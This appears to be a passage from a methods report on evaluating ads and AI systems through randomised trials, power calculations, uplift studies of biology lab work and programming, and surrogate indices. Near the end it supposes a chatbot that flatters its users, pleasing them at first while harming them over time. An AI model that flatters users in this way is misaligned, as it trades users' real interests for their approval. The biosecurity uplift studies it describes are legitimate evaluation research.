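Even with an advertising platform's records of billions of views and purchases, comparing people who saw an ad with people who didn't, without running an experiment, can give a wrong estimate of the ad's effect. A large data set reduces chance error, but it doesn't remove differences between the two groups that existed before the ad.

When an effect is tiny, existing differences between the groups being compared can easily be larger. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, consider an ad that costs half a cent to show and earns $30 for each extra sale, so it breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000. They calculate that if the targeted people have a "10% higher" chance of buying anyway, that difference is 600 times the effect of the ad. The figure of 600 requires a large gap of 10 percentage points.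 But even if 1.1% of targeted people and 1% of others would buy without the ad, the gap of 0.1 points is six times the effect.

Ignoring a trial's control group can reverse the sign of the estimated effect. Lewis and colleagues describe a trial at Yahoo with 1,577,256 of a retailer's customers, 81% of whom were in a group that could see its ads. Sales were nearly 5% higher in that group than in the control group, but the difference was not significant. The researchers then ignored the control group and compared customers who had seen the ads with those in the same group who had not. This estimate was three times as large and highly significant, but in the wrong direction, so the ads appeared to reduce sales. This happened because people who spent more time on Yahoo bought less from this retailer whether or not they saw its ads.

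In another Yahoo campaign, the bias was in the opposite direction and overstated the ad's effect. People who saw a one-day ad searched for the brand about twice as often that day, but searches also jumped among control users who saw an unrelated ad, because both groups were online that day and searching more in general. The ad itself raised brand searches by 5.1%.

Search ads are especially prone to this error because they appear when someone is already looking for the product. A person who types "ebay shoes" will probably go to eBay with or without an ad. Suppose 200 people click eBay's ad, but 180 of them would otherwise have clicked the free link further down the page. Then the ad brought in only 20 extra visitors. The economists Blake, Nosko and Tadelis measured this by switching eBay's search ads off experimentally and counting how many visitors still arrived. Lewis and colleagues report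 that the three economists estimated eBay had been wasting tens of millions of dollars a year.

Facebook's lift studies made it possible to check whether better statistical adjustment produces accurate estimates. Researchers can set aside the control group, estimate the effect from the test group alone, and compare the estimate with the randomised result. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2016) did this for 12 studies in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*. The adjusted estimates were sometimes close to the randomised result, but it was difficult to predict when they would be.

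The later comparison, *Close Enough?*, covers 663 experiments and 1,673 outcomes, with a median of about 7.4 million users per experiment. Gordon and colleagues had more than 5,000 facts about each user, including age, interests, past purchases and Facebook's own estimate of how likely the person was to respond. They tried matching, which compares viewers with non-viewers who were about equally likely to see the ad. They also tried double machine learning, which predicts both who will see the ad and who will buy, and uses those predictions to adjust the comparison.

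| Outcome | Median lift, randomised | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The better method overstated the median lift for final steps almost fivefold, and its estimates differed significantly from the randomised ones for 75% of the outcomes. Bhargava and Swanson, presenting what appears to be the same set of outcomes, give even higher medians for double machine learning (143%, 126% and 68%). The size of the error is therefore uncertain, but both sources report overestimates. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods, because whether someone sees an ad depends on details of each auction that Facebook does not keep.

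AI developers have detailed logs, but comparing users' outcomes in them can mislead, because people often turn to a chatbot when something has already gone wrong. Someone who asks about chest pain is more likely than other users to be in hospital a week later, whatever the chatbot replies. Adjusting for age and past conversations would remove some of that difference, but the developer usually can't know how much remains.

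### Sample sizes for AI evaluations

Exam results are far less noisy than shopping, and a 3-point effect on a pass rate is much larger than most effects of ads. The school would still need more pupils than it has. Researchers usually plan for 80% *statistical power*, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if it doesn't. For two proportions p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

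n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For pass rates of 57% and 60%, the formula gives about 4,230 pupils per group. Because the difference is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many pupils.

This assumes that the school authority assigns pupils one by one. Assigning whole classes reduces interference, but pupils in the same class share a teacher, so their results tend to be alike and each extra classmate adds less information. The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variation in results that lies between classes. If it is 0.15 and classes have 25 pupils, the required number grows by a factor of

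1 + (25 − 1) × 0.15 = 4.6,

to about 19,500 pupils, or nearly 780 classes, per group.

Rare harms need still larger trials. Suppose a serious harm, such as poisoning by a wrong dose of medicine, normally affects 1 person in 100,000 over the study period, and a chatbot doubles the rate to 2 in 100,000. By the same formula, the trial would need about 2.35 million people per group, with roughly 24 cases in the group without the chatbot and 47 in the group with it.

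| Effect to detect | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| Pass rate falls from 60% to 57%, pupils assigned singly | 4,230 |
| The same fall, classes of 25 assigned together | 19,500 |
| Average sales rise from $7.00 to $7.35 | 721,000 |
| Harm rises from 1 to 2 in 100,000 | 2,350,000 |

The last row holds only if the evaluator hears about every case. If only one in ten comes to light, the trial needs ten times as many people. An effect this hard to detect can still matter, because among 100 million users the doubling would mean 1,000 more people harmed.

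### Interpreting a null result

A *null result* is a difference that is not statistically significant. A small trial will probably give a null result whether or not the system has an effect. With 200 pupils per group, the school has only about a 9% chance of detecting a true fall of 3 points. Even so, people often read a null result as evidence that the system has no effect.

The confidence interval is more informative than the result of a significance test. The school had already decided to switch off full solutions if the tutor lowered the pass rate by at least 2 points. The table shows three possible results, assuming that pupils are assigned individually.

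| Pupils per group | Difference in pass rate | 95% confidence interval | What the school can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −3 points | −13 to +7 | Very little |
| 20,000 | −0.3 points | −1.3 to +0.7 | A fall of 2 points is unlikely |
| 200,000 | −0.4 points | −0.7 to −0.1 | The tutor probably does harm, but less than the threshold |

The first two are both null results, but only the second is good evidence that the tutor is acceptable. The third is statistically significant, yet it requires no action under the school's own rule. An evaluator who wants to claim that a system is safe should therefore state the largest tolerable harm in advance, then check whether the interval excludes any larger harm.

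The retailer's trial at Yahoo found no statistically significant effect on sales, but it could not rule out a profitable one. The estimated 5% rise in sales would have been very profitable, and Lewis and colleagues calculate that if the ads had only just paid for themselves, the trial would have had a 21% chance of detecting any effect. Cancelling the campaign because the trial "found no effect" would have been a mistake. Similarly, the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no significant change in polarisation, but they ruled out only changes outside their confidence intervals.

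If none of the n people in a trial is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/n. A trial of 1,000 users with no poisonings is compatible with a rate of 3 in 1,000, which is 300 times the normal rate in the earlier example.

Even a precise null result concerns only the average, so it can still hide pupils whom the tutor helps and others whom it harms.

### Getting more from the same number of people

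The simplest way to increase power without adding people is to make the groups equal. The retailer's 81:19 split gave about as much precision as an even split of 970,000 customers would have, so it wasted more than a third of the sample.

A finer outcome measure also helps. A pass rate counts a pupil who misses the pass mark by one point the same as one who scores zero. If exam scores follow a bell curve and the tutor lowers everyone's score by the same amount, a trial that compares average scores needs about 2,650 pupils per group, instead of the 4,230 needed to compare pass rates.

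Information from before the trial can reduce the noise further. If last year's scores correlate at 0.7 with this year's, they account for 0.7², or 49%, of the variation, and adjusting for them cuts the number needed to about 1,350. The gain depends on how well the earlier data predict the outcome. In the retailer's trial, adjusting for age, sex and state barely helped. A follow-up trial used two years of each customer's purchases, equal groups, and control ads to identify who would have seen the retailer's ads. It again found a rise of about 5%, this time statistically significant, though the confidence interval was still wide.

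Evaluators can also measure something that happens more often. In the trial with the sports retailer, the t-statistic for the number of people visiting the site was about 40, compared with 3.45 for sales. For the chatbot, the evaluator might count people who were about to take a wrong dose but noticed in time. If such near misses rise from 1 to 2 in 1,000, about 23,500 people per group are enough to detect the change, a hundredth of the number needed for poisonings. However, the frequent event can change independently of the important one. An ad can attract visitors who buy nothing, and a chatbot that makes users more anxious might increase reports of near misses without increasing poisonings. Extending the study to collect more cases of the real outcome does not always help, because noise can build up faster than the effect.

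Finally, evaluators can pool trials. *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2017) combined 432 experiments on Google's display network, with an average of 4 million users each. The median lift was 17% for site visits and 8% for conversions such as purchases, and together the experiments left practically no doubt that the ads worked on average. Ten school districts that could each recruit only 423 pupils per group could likewise reach 4,230 per group by pooling their trials. They would have to include every trial, because pooling only the significant ones would exaggerate the effect.

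Pooled experiments can make observational data useful. In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) used 2,226 randomised experiments at Meta to train a model that predicts a campaign's measured effect from ordinary records, such as budgets, click rates and sales credited to the last ad clicked. The model can then be applied to untested campaigns. In the paper's April 2026 version, its predictions account for 88% of the variation between campaigns in extra conversions per dollar, compared with 19% for last-click credit alone. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) proposes extending the method from campaigns to individuals, with a random holdout for every audience so that normal business keeps producing new experiments.

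A company could try something similar with its chatbot, but it would need hundreds of experiments and would have to keep running new ones. The share of variation that PIE explained dropped to 37% when it had only 50 experiments to learn from. When Gordon and colleagues used campaigns from 2019 to predict those from 2020, PIE explained 60% of the variation, compared with 81% when it was trained on 2020 campaigns. A chatbot can change more in a year than an advertising platform does, so the company's older experiments could lose even more of their predictive value.

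## Running a trial of people who use an AI system

*Human uplift studies* measure how access to an AI system changes what people achieve at a difficult job, usually by giving access to a random half of the participants. Researchers have to recruit the participants, give them the job and check the results, whereas an advertising platform can put millions of people into an experiment without asking them to do anything. These studies are used to examine benefits, such as faster programming, and dangers, such as help with making a biological weapon. Despite the name, some have found that AI made no clear difference or slowed people down.

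### Designing the trial

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran the largest public trial of whether chatbots help beginners with risky laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. (An LLM, or large language model, is the technology behind a chatbot.) This section uses that design to illustrate the decisions any such trial requires, roughly in the order researchers face them.

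The *task* should resemble the activity that worries people, but be safe and short enough to study. Active Site modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a low-risk virus that cannot reproduce on its own. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Two further tasks tested whether participants could handle liquids accurately and measure genetic material. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They did not have to buy supplies, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into a single project, so completing every task would not show that someone could make a dangerous virus alone.

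The main *outcome* was whether a participant completed all three core tasks within eight weeks, since a participant who failed any one of them could not produce the virus. Naming one main outcome in advance prevents researchers from measuring many outcomes and emphasising whichever looks best. Hong and colleagues also recorded success on each task and progress through its steps.

A trial's *arms* are the groups it compares. In this trial, 76 people could use only the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. Everyone worked in 39 four-hour sessions on devices the study supplied. Software blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for the internet-only group, and neither group could message anyone for help. An independent statistician assigned people to groups using a public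 source of random numbers at a time fixed beforehand, so nobody could repeat the draw to get a result they preferred.

Training matters because a beginner who writes poor prompts may get little from a good model. All 153 participants took a four-hour course on using language models before random assignment to groups, so the course could not make the groups differ.

*Blinding* means hiding who is in which group. Participants knew whether they had a chatbot, but almost none of the staff knew which participants had one. Two coordinators collected samples under code names and shuffled the two groups' samples together before anyone measured them. After the last session, the team decided that the materials it had supplied made one success threshold too strict. It lowered the threshold before learning who was in which group, so it could not have chosen the new figure to favour either group.

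Finally, researchers set out their calculations in an *analysis plan* before they can see which ones give the answer they want. Active Site registered the trial before it began and the statistical plan before unblinding. The main analysis was by intention to treat, so it covered all 153 people, including 25 who left early or missed too many sessions.

### What happened in the laboratory

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

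On single tasks, the AI group usually did slightly better. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the completion rates:

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids accurately | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |

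The clearest difference was in growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. Even there, the difference in completion rates just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but that comparison is weaker evidence because it excludes some randomised participants.

Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that a larger share of the AI group than of the other group had completed 21 of them. These 21 leads are not independent evidence, because the steps follow one another and a group in which more people start a task will tend to stay ahead at each later step. In a statistical model that accounted for this order, the probability that AI helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

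The team combined all five tasks in another model to get one overall figure, allowing for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Still, it suggests that AI helped modestly with most steps and that a threefold improvement on a typical task is unlikely.

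The trial was too small to answer its main question because the work was harder than expected. Active Site had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a difference that 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with the usual 80% power would have taken about 320 people per group.

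One explanation for why the models didn't help more is that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, the skill that people acquire by practice and cannot easily put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold and move things. Another explanation is that the advice was wrong. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the AI group's chat transcripts and notebooks for the DNA task. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing the right materials, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded. But many of the 56 had ordered both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. Poor manual skill was therefore a smaller obstacle than it had seemed,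 although the people who planned correctly may also have been better at lab work.

### The same question on a computer

Another study of beginners, using models of the same generation, got a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long problem each, either with AI or without it. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

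The models working alone often scored higher than the people using them. On these problems, a beginner would often have done better by copying the model's answer than by trying to improve on it.

That result helps explain the contrast with the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues studied people, but they still measured answers, which they marked against a key. A person can submit a model's correct answer and receive the marks, so a high score for the model's content carries over almost directly to the person using it. In Active Site's laboratory, the participant had to understand the advice, notice any mistakes in it and keep cells alive for weeks. A model's score on written questions doesn't measure those later steps.

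The two figures differ in too many ways to show how much of the benefit is lost between computer tasks and lab work. One is a ratio of accuracy and the other a ratio of success rates, and the participants, tasks and time limits all differed. The computer study also had a looser design, since the ten people without a science background alternated by a fixed rule instead of at random. Still, the contrast is a good reason not to treat a fourfold gain in correct answers as a fourfold gain in the ability to make something.

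The gap may also depend on the user. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology could benefit more than beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. Neither study tested this properly. Active Site found no sign that prior experience changed the effect on growing cells, but nearly all its participants had very little experience.

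### What forecasters had expected

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the laboratory results before they were known. The group included 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives the median forecast of the share of participants who would complete the core tasks.

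| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. Yet they expected AI to multiply the success rate by only about 1.3, while the superforecasters expected AI to double it. The groups were small, so the ranking of the forecasters is uncertain.

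Results are easier to interpret if forecasts are collected first, because nobody can then claim the outcome was obvious. The forecasts also show how much the results matter to people's wider judgements. Parry and colleagues asked for the probability that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The median was 0.7% when they were told to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

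No one appears to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with newer models as of early December 2026, although Active Site has said it intends to run one. Forecasters expected that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat, barely more than in 2025. One reason to expect a higher rate is that, according to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and cope better with badly written prompts. But this finding comes from judging the models' answers, and the 2025 trial showed that such judgements can be poor predictors of what beginners achieve.

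### Developers who thought they were faster

Another problem, seen in uplift studies of ordinary work, is that participants misjudge their own results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers who maintain large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 tasks from their own work, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. Randomising tasks instead of people lets researchers compare each programmer's work with and without AI, which removes much of the noise from differences in skill.

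Dubach (2026) reports that programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, though they believed it had made them 20% faster. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the size of the slowdown was uncertain, but even the low end contradicted the programmers' impression. A company that had relied on a staff survey would have wrongly concluded that AI sped up the work.

METR began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025. Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn’t Moved* reports that the experiment covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers who had taken part before were 18% faster with AI, and new recruits were 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included a slowdown.

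METR itself does not trust these figures. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that more and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the other five, so it saves 25% overall. If the developer holds back the five that AI speeds up, the experiment will find no saving. METR also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part. Time was hard to measure for developers who had several AI agents working at once, because an hour spent supervising three tasks cannot be assigned to any one of them.

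Becker and colleagues think developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but they call their data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

Surveys are easier to run, but the earlier trial is a reason to doubt them. In a May survey (METR, 2026), respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed and a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 result, reported smaller gains in value than any other group.

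If people will not work without AI, researchers can give everyone AI and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot in which participants used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of working time to make the same AI training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone was given the same task, participants could not hold back the tasks on which AI helps most. But this design cannot show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

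### Problems particular to AI

Medical researchers have run randomised controlled trials (RCTs) for decades, but an AI system, unlike a drug, can change during the trial. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people who had run uplift studies what goes wrong. The interviewees' studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

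The problem most specific to AI was that the model can change during a study, sometimes without notice. One interviewee saw a model refuse more requests after an update, and the researchers no longer had access to the earlier version. If everyone gets the update on the same day, the comparison between groups remains fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If only some participants get it, people in the same group are receiving different treatments. Active Site's AI group got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the end of the study and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week, so the result can't be attributed to any one model.

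The interviewees' main remedy is for developers to guarantee researchers a fixed, labelled version of the model for the length of the study. This makes the result easier to interpret but can make it out of date, because real users would move on to the newer model. Active Site chose to keep its trial close to real use.

Another difficulty is keeping AI away from the control group. Anyone with a phone can open a chatbot, whereas a patient given a placebo can rarely get the real drug. If an AI system raises the success rate by 10 percentage points, but three in ten people in the control group secretly use something equally good, the measured difference shrinks to 7 points. Researchers can block websites, monitor devices and keep the groups apart. They can also let participants admit at the end that they broke the rules, without losing any pay. In Active Site's exit survey, four of the 76 people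 in the internet group admitted to occasional use of AI, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

As AI becomes part of search engines and office software, a control group strictly blocked from using it resembles fewer and fewer real people. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees want researchers to state which tools the AI replaces and to agree on standard control conditions for common settings, so that readers can compare studies.

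Users also get better at using AI. An interviewee from an AI company thought that someone who had never used a chatbot might show little uplift now but succeed after six months of practice. A trial that is accurate about today's users can therefore underestimate the effect of the same model next year. Researchers can test participants' skill with AI beforehand, balance it between the groups, or offer training. Active Site's four-hour course may not have been enough, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, which might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

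Some of the proposals would help with several problems at once. A staged release, for example, provides a control group without any recruiting. Shared libraries of tasks would save each team from inventing its own. These suggestions come from interviews in mid-2025 and are untested. Only one of the 16 interviewees worked at an AI company, although several of the remedies need such companies' cooperation.

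### Testing a hypothesis or describing what people do

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Three of the five people with ChatGPT completed a three-day procedure on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, four people in the ChatGPT group and three in the internet group had completed it.

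They concluded from this experience that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for uplift studies, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. They prefer detailed records of where people go wrong and how they respond to the AI. While preparing the pilot, for example, they noticed that a version of ChatGPT with voice and video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. A pass rate would not have revealed this error. Knowing about it suggests how to make the product more useful and where a safeguard might stop someone dangerous.

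*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) presents nearly the opposite view. Its 33 guidelines, drawn mostly from medicine, psychology and economics, recommend stronger statistical evidence than those fields usually require. A new causal claim should have a P-value below 0.005 instead of the customary 0.05, which requires about 70% more participants for the same statistical power.

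Differences between people are a weak reason to skip a statistical test, since randomisation and large samples are meant to handle them. Without a test, readers could easily read too much into three successes against one. If ChatGPT had no effect, chance would still give its users a lead at least that large about one time in four. But a strict threshold for significance makes false alarms rarer and missed dangers more common, and a government worried about biological weapons may consider a missed danger the worse mistake.

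A large trial can do both. The guidelines recommend estimating the size of an effect, with a confidence interval, over reporting only whether it is statistically significant. Active Site learned little from testing its main hypothesis because so few people completed the task, but it learned more from records of intermediate steps. Other researchers then used its transcripts to find where the models' advice had failed. Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend choosing a task that almost nobody in the control group can complete, so that any uplift will stand out. But if almost nobody in the AI group can complete it either, as happened in Active Site's trial, researchers learn little about uplift unless they also measure partial progress.

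### Fitting trials to release dates

Even a well-run trial may come too late to affect a decision. Luca Righetti, a senior author on the Active Site study, discusses this in a post for METR. AI companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release. The Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year, and four leading models came out while the participants were in the laboratory. The sessions ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026.

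Righetti thinks such trials are limited more by a shortage of people who can organise them than by money. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with his figures of $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. Most of the trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model for the same participants to use would be cheap. A benchmark can be rerun on every new model, but it loses much of its value for ruling out danger once models score higher than experts.

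Righetti proposes running large trials about every six months, separately from any one release. Companies would keep using quick benchmarks for each new model, and the trials would show how far to trust those benchmarks. Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly suggest using large studies to identify the points at which AI helps people. Testers would then turn those points into benchmarks that they can run on any model.

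Under this schedule, companies would release some models before anyone had tested them on people. Suppose a model comes out just after one trial has begun and has to wait six months for the next. If that trial also takes eight weeks, followed by six months of analysis, the results arrive about 14 months after the release. Later trials should be faster than the first, but the results for such a model will still arrive after its release.

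Righetti accepts the gap only where a company can reverse its decision. If a model runs on the company's own computers and a trial finds that it helps people do something dangerous, the company can tighten the filters or withdraw the model. A few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely in that time. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. The evidence has to come before such a release, or before any release where a single misuse could be catastrophic.

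To reverse a decision, a company also needs safeguards that are ready to use. Filters for dangerous biology questions probably took teams of engineers months to build, so a company that started work on them only after a worrying trial result would leave its model without them in the meantime. Righetti therefore advises companies to build and test safeguards before any trial shows a need for them, and to decide in advance which result would make them switch the safeguards on.

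## Measuring effects that appear late

Active Site tested whether AI helped participants in its laboratory over eight weeks. Some effects of AI would take longer to appear. A pupil who relies on an AI tutor may not struggle until a harder course begins a year later, and the loss of expertise that Denton and colleagues warn about would build up over months or years. An evaluator can wait for such an effect or try to predict it from something that happens sooner.

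### Why waiting longer can make an estimate worse

Suppose an ad raises sales most in its first week and less in each later week. A retailer that measures sales for longer captures more of the effect, but it also adds weeks of ordinary shopping that have nothing to do with the ad. Lewis and colleagues show that this extra noise soon outweighs the gain. If people's spending varies independently from week to week, the standard error of the total grows with the square root of the number of weeks, T:

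t = √(N/2) × sum of weekly effects / (√T × weekly standard deviation).

The table continues the retailer example, with a million people in each group. The weekly effects are invented. The weekly standard deviation is $53, which gives $75 over two weeks.

| Weeks measured | Total effect per customer | Standard error | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.20 | $0.075 | 2.7 |
| 2 | $0.35 | $0.106 | 3.3 |
| 4 | $0.44 | $0.150 | 2.9 |
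| 8 | $0.48 | $0.212 | 2.3 |
| 26 | $0.50 | $0.382 | 1.3 |

The total keeps growing, but after half a year the retailer can no longer tell it from chance. Lewis and colleagues derive an approximate rule that including another week improves precision only if that week's effect is more than half the average weekly effect so far. After two weeks the average is 17.5 cents, so the third week would have to add about 9 cents. Nobody knows in advance how fast an effect will fade, so choosing a window takes judgement, and Lewis and colleagues usually choose one to four weeks. A short window can overstate the effect if an ad only makes people buy sooner what they would have bought anyway, because sales rise at first but the total effect is zero.

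The rule is less discouraging for some effects of AI. If a chatbot weakens its users' skills a little more each month, each month's effect is larger than the average so far, so waiting helps. The rule also applies only to outcomes that add up over time, such as sales. Exam scores are no noisier in June than in December, so a school can choose the later date without adding noise.

But waiting also gives people time to leave. Suppose each group has 1,000 pupils, of whom 570 would pass with the tutor and 600 without it. If 100 of the pupils who would have failed with the tutor drop the course before the exam, 570 of the remaining 900 pass, or 63%, so the tutor appears to raise the pass rate by 3 points. Analysing everyone as assigned does not solve the problem, because nobody knows how the missing pupils would have done. The school can report a range for the tutor group, from 57% if all the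 missing pupils would have failed to 67% if all would have passed.

The AI system being evaluated can itself cause people to be missing from the follow-up data. In an online programming course, students randomly assigned access to GPT-4 were 4.3 percentage points less likely to take an optional exam.

Products also change during a long study. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) pools what 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities knew about predicting long-run effects. It notes that many long experiments test "an evolving treatment rather than a single fixed intervention", because engineers keep updating the product that one of the groups uses. The outcome then depends on a sequence of versions, which the paper writes as Y(Z₁, Z₂, …, Zₜ). Pupils' June exam results reflect every version of the maths tutor they used, so a pupil who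 starts with the latest version might do better or worse.

### How often early and late effects disagree

Most experiments on online platforms last two weeks or less, though the companies care about results over quarters and years. The specialists mostly agreed that early effects rarely reverse, which would otherwise be a serious problem for such short experiments. Netflix reviewed 200 experiments and found that the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of them. Microsoft could not find any experiment in which a significant effect in one direction later became significant in the other.

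The size of an effect can change over time. When Pinterest added notification badges, daily users rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. On the music service Pandora, the effect of playing more ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

Most of the reversals that Sigerson and colleagues list involve the quality of content. Facebook switched off some quality controls, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active, with about 0.4% more posts shown to them, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. When Bing deliberately gave people worse search results, they searched more to finish the same task, then gradually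 came back less often.

A chatbot that flatters its users could follow the same pattern as clickbait, pleasing them for a month and driving them away within two years. The general finding that reversals are rare gives only limited reassurance about AI. It concerns business outcomes such as activity and revenue, and a product can keep people active for years while making them worse at their jobs. Sigerson and colleagues also acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies tend to stop experiments early when the effects are very large, so long-running experiments are not typical.

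### Surrogates and the surrogate index

A *surrogate* is an early measurement used in place of a later outcome. Cancer researchers, for example, may measure whether a tumour shrinks instead of waiting to see how long patients live. The simplest surrogate is an early version of the outcome itself, such as visits to a website over two weeks instead of six months. Some specialists found this hard to improve on, but it isn't available when the outcome happens only once, like a final exam.

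Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several early measurements into one prediction. The method needs two sets of data. The first comes from the past and records people's background characteristics (X), their early measurements (S) and their later outcome (Y). It does not need to record whether anyone received the treatment. From these data, the evaluator estimates

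h(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

which is the average later outcome among people with early measurements s and background x. This function is the *surrogate index*.

The second set of data comes from a trial in which the evaluator knows each participant's background, group and early measurements, but not yet the later outcome. The evaluator calculates h for every participant and compares the groups:

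estimated long-term effect = mean of h with the treatment − mean of h without it.

In the simplest case, this means multiplying each early effect by a weight learned from past data and adding the results. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 2 points and reading scores by 1 point. In past data, the graduation rate is 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra maths point and 1 percentage point higher for each extra reading point. The predicted effect on graduation is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2 percentage points.

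The prediction is right, apart from chance, under three assumptions:

- Assignment in the trial is valid. Random assignment ensures this.
- The treatment affects the later outcome only through the early measurements. Two people with the same background and the same early measurements then have the same prospects, whether or not they were treated.
- The link between the early measurements and the later outcome is the same in the trial as in the past data.

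Athey and colleagues tested the method using nine years of data on participants in a Californian job training programme from the 1980s. They pretended not to know the later outcomes in Riverside, where 5,445 people had taken part in a randomised trial, and built the index from the records of 13,725 people at three other sites. The programme actually raised the employment rate in Riverside by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the nine years.

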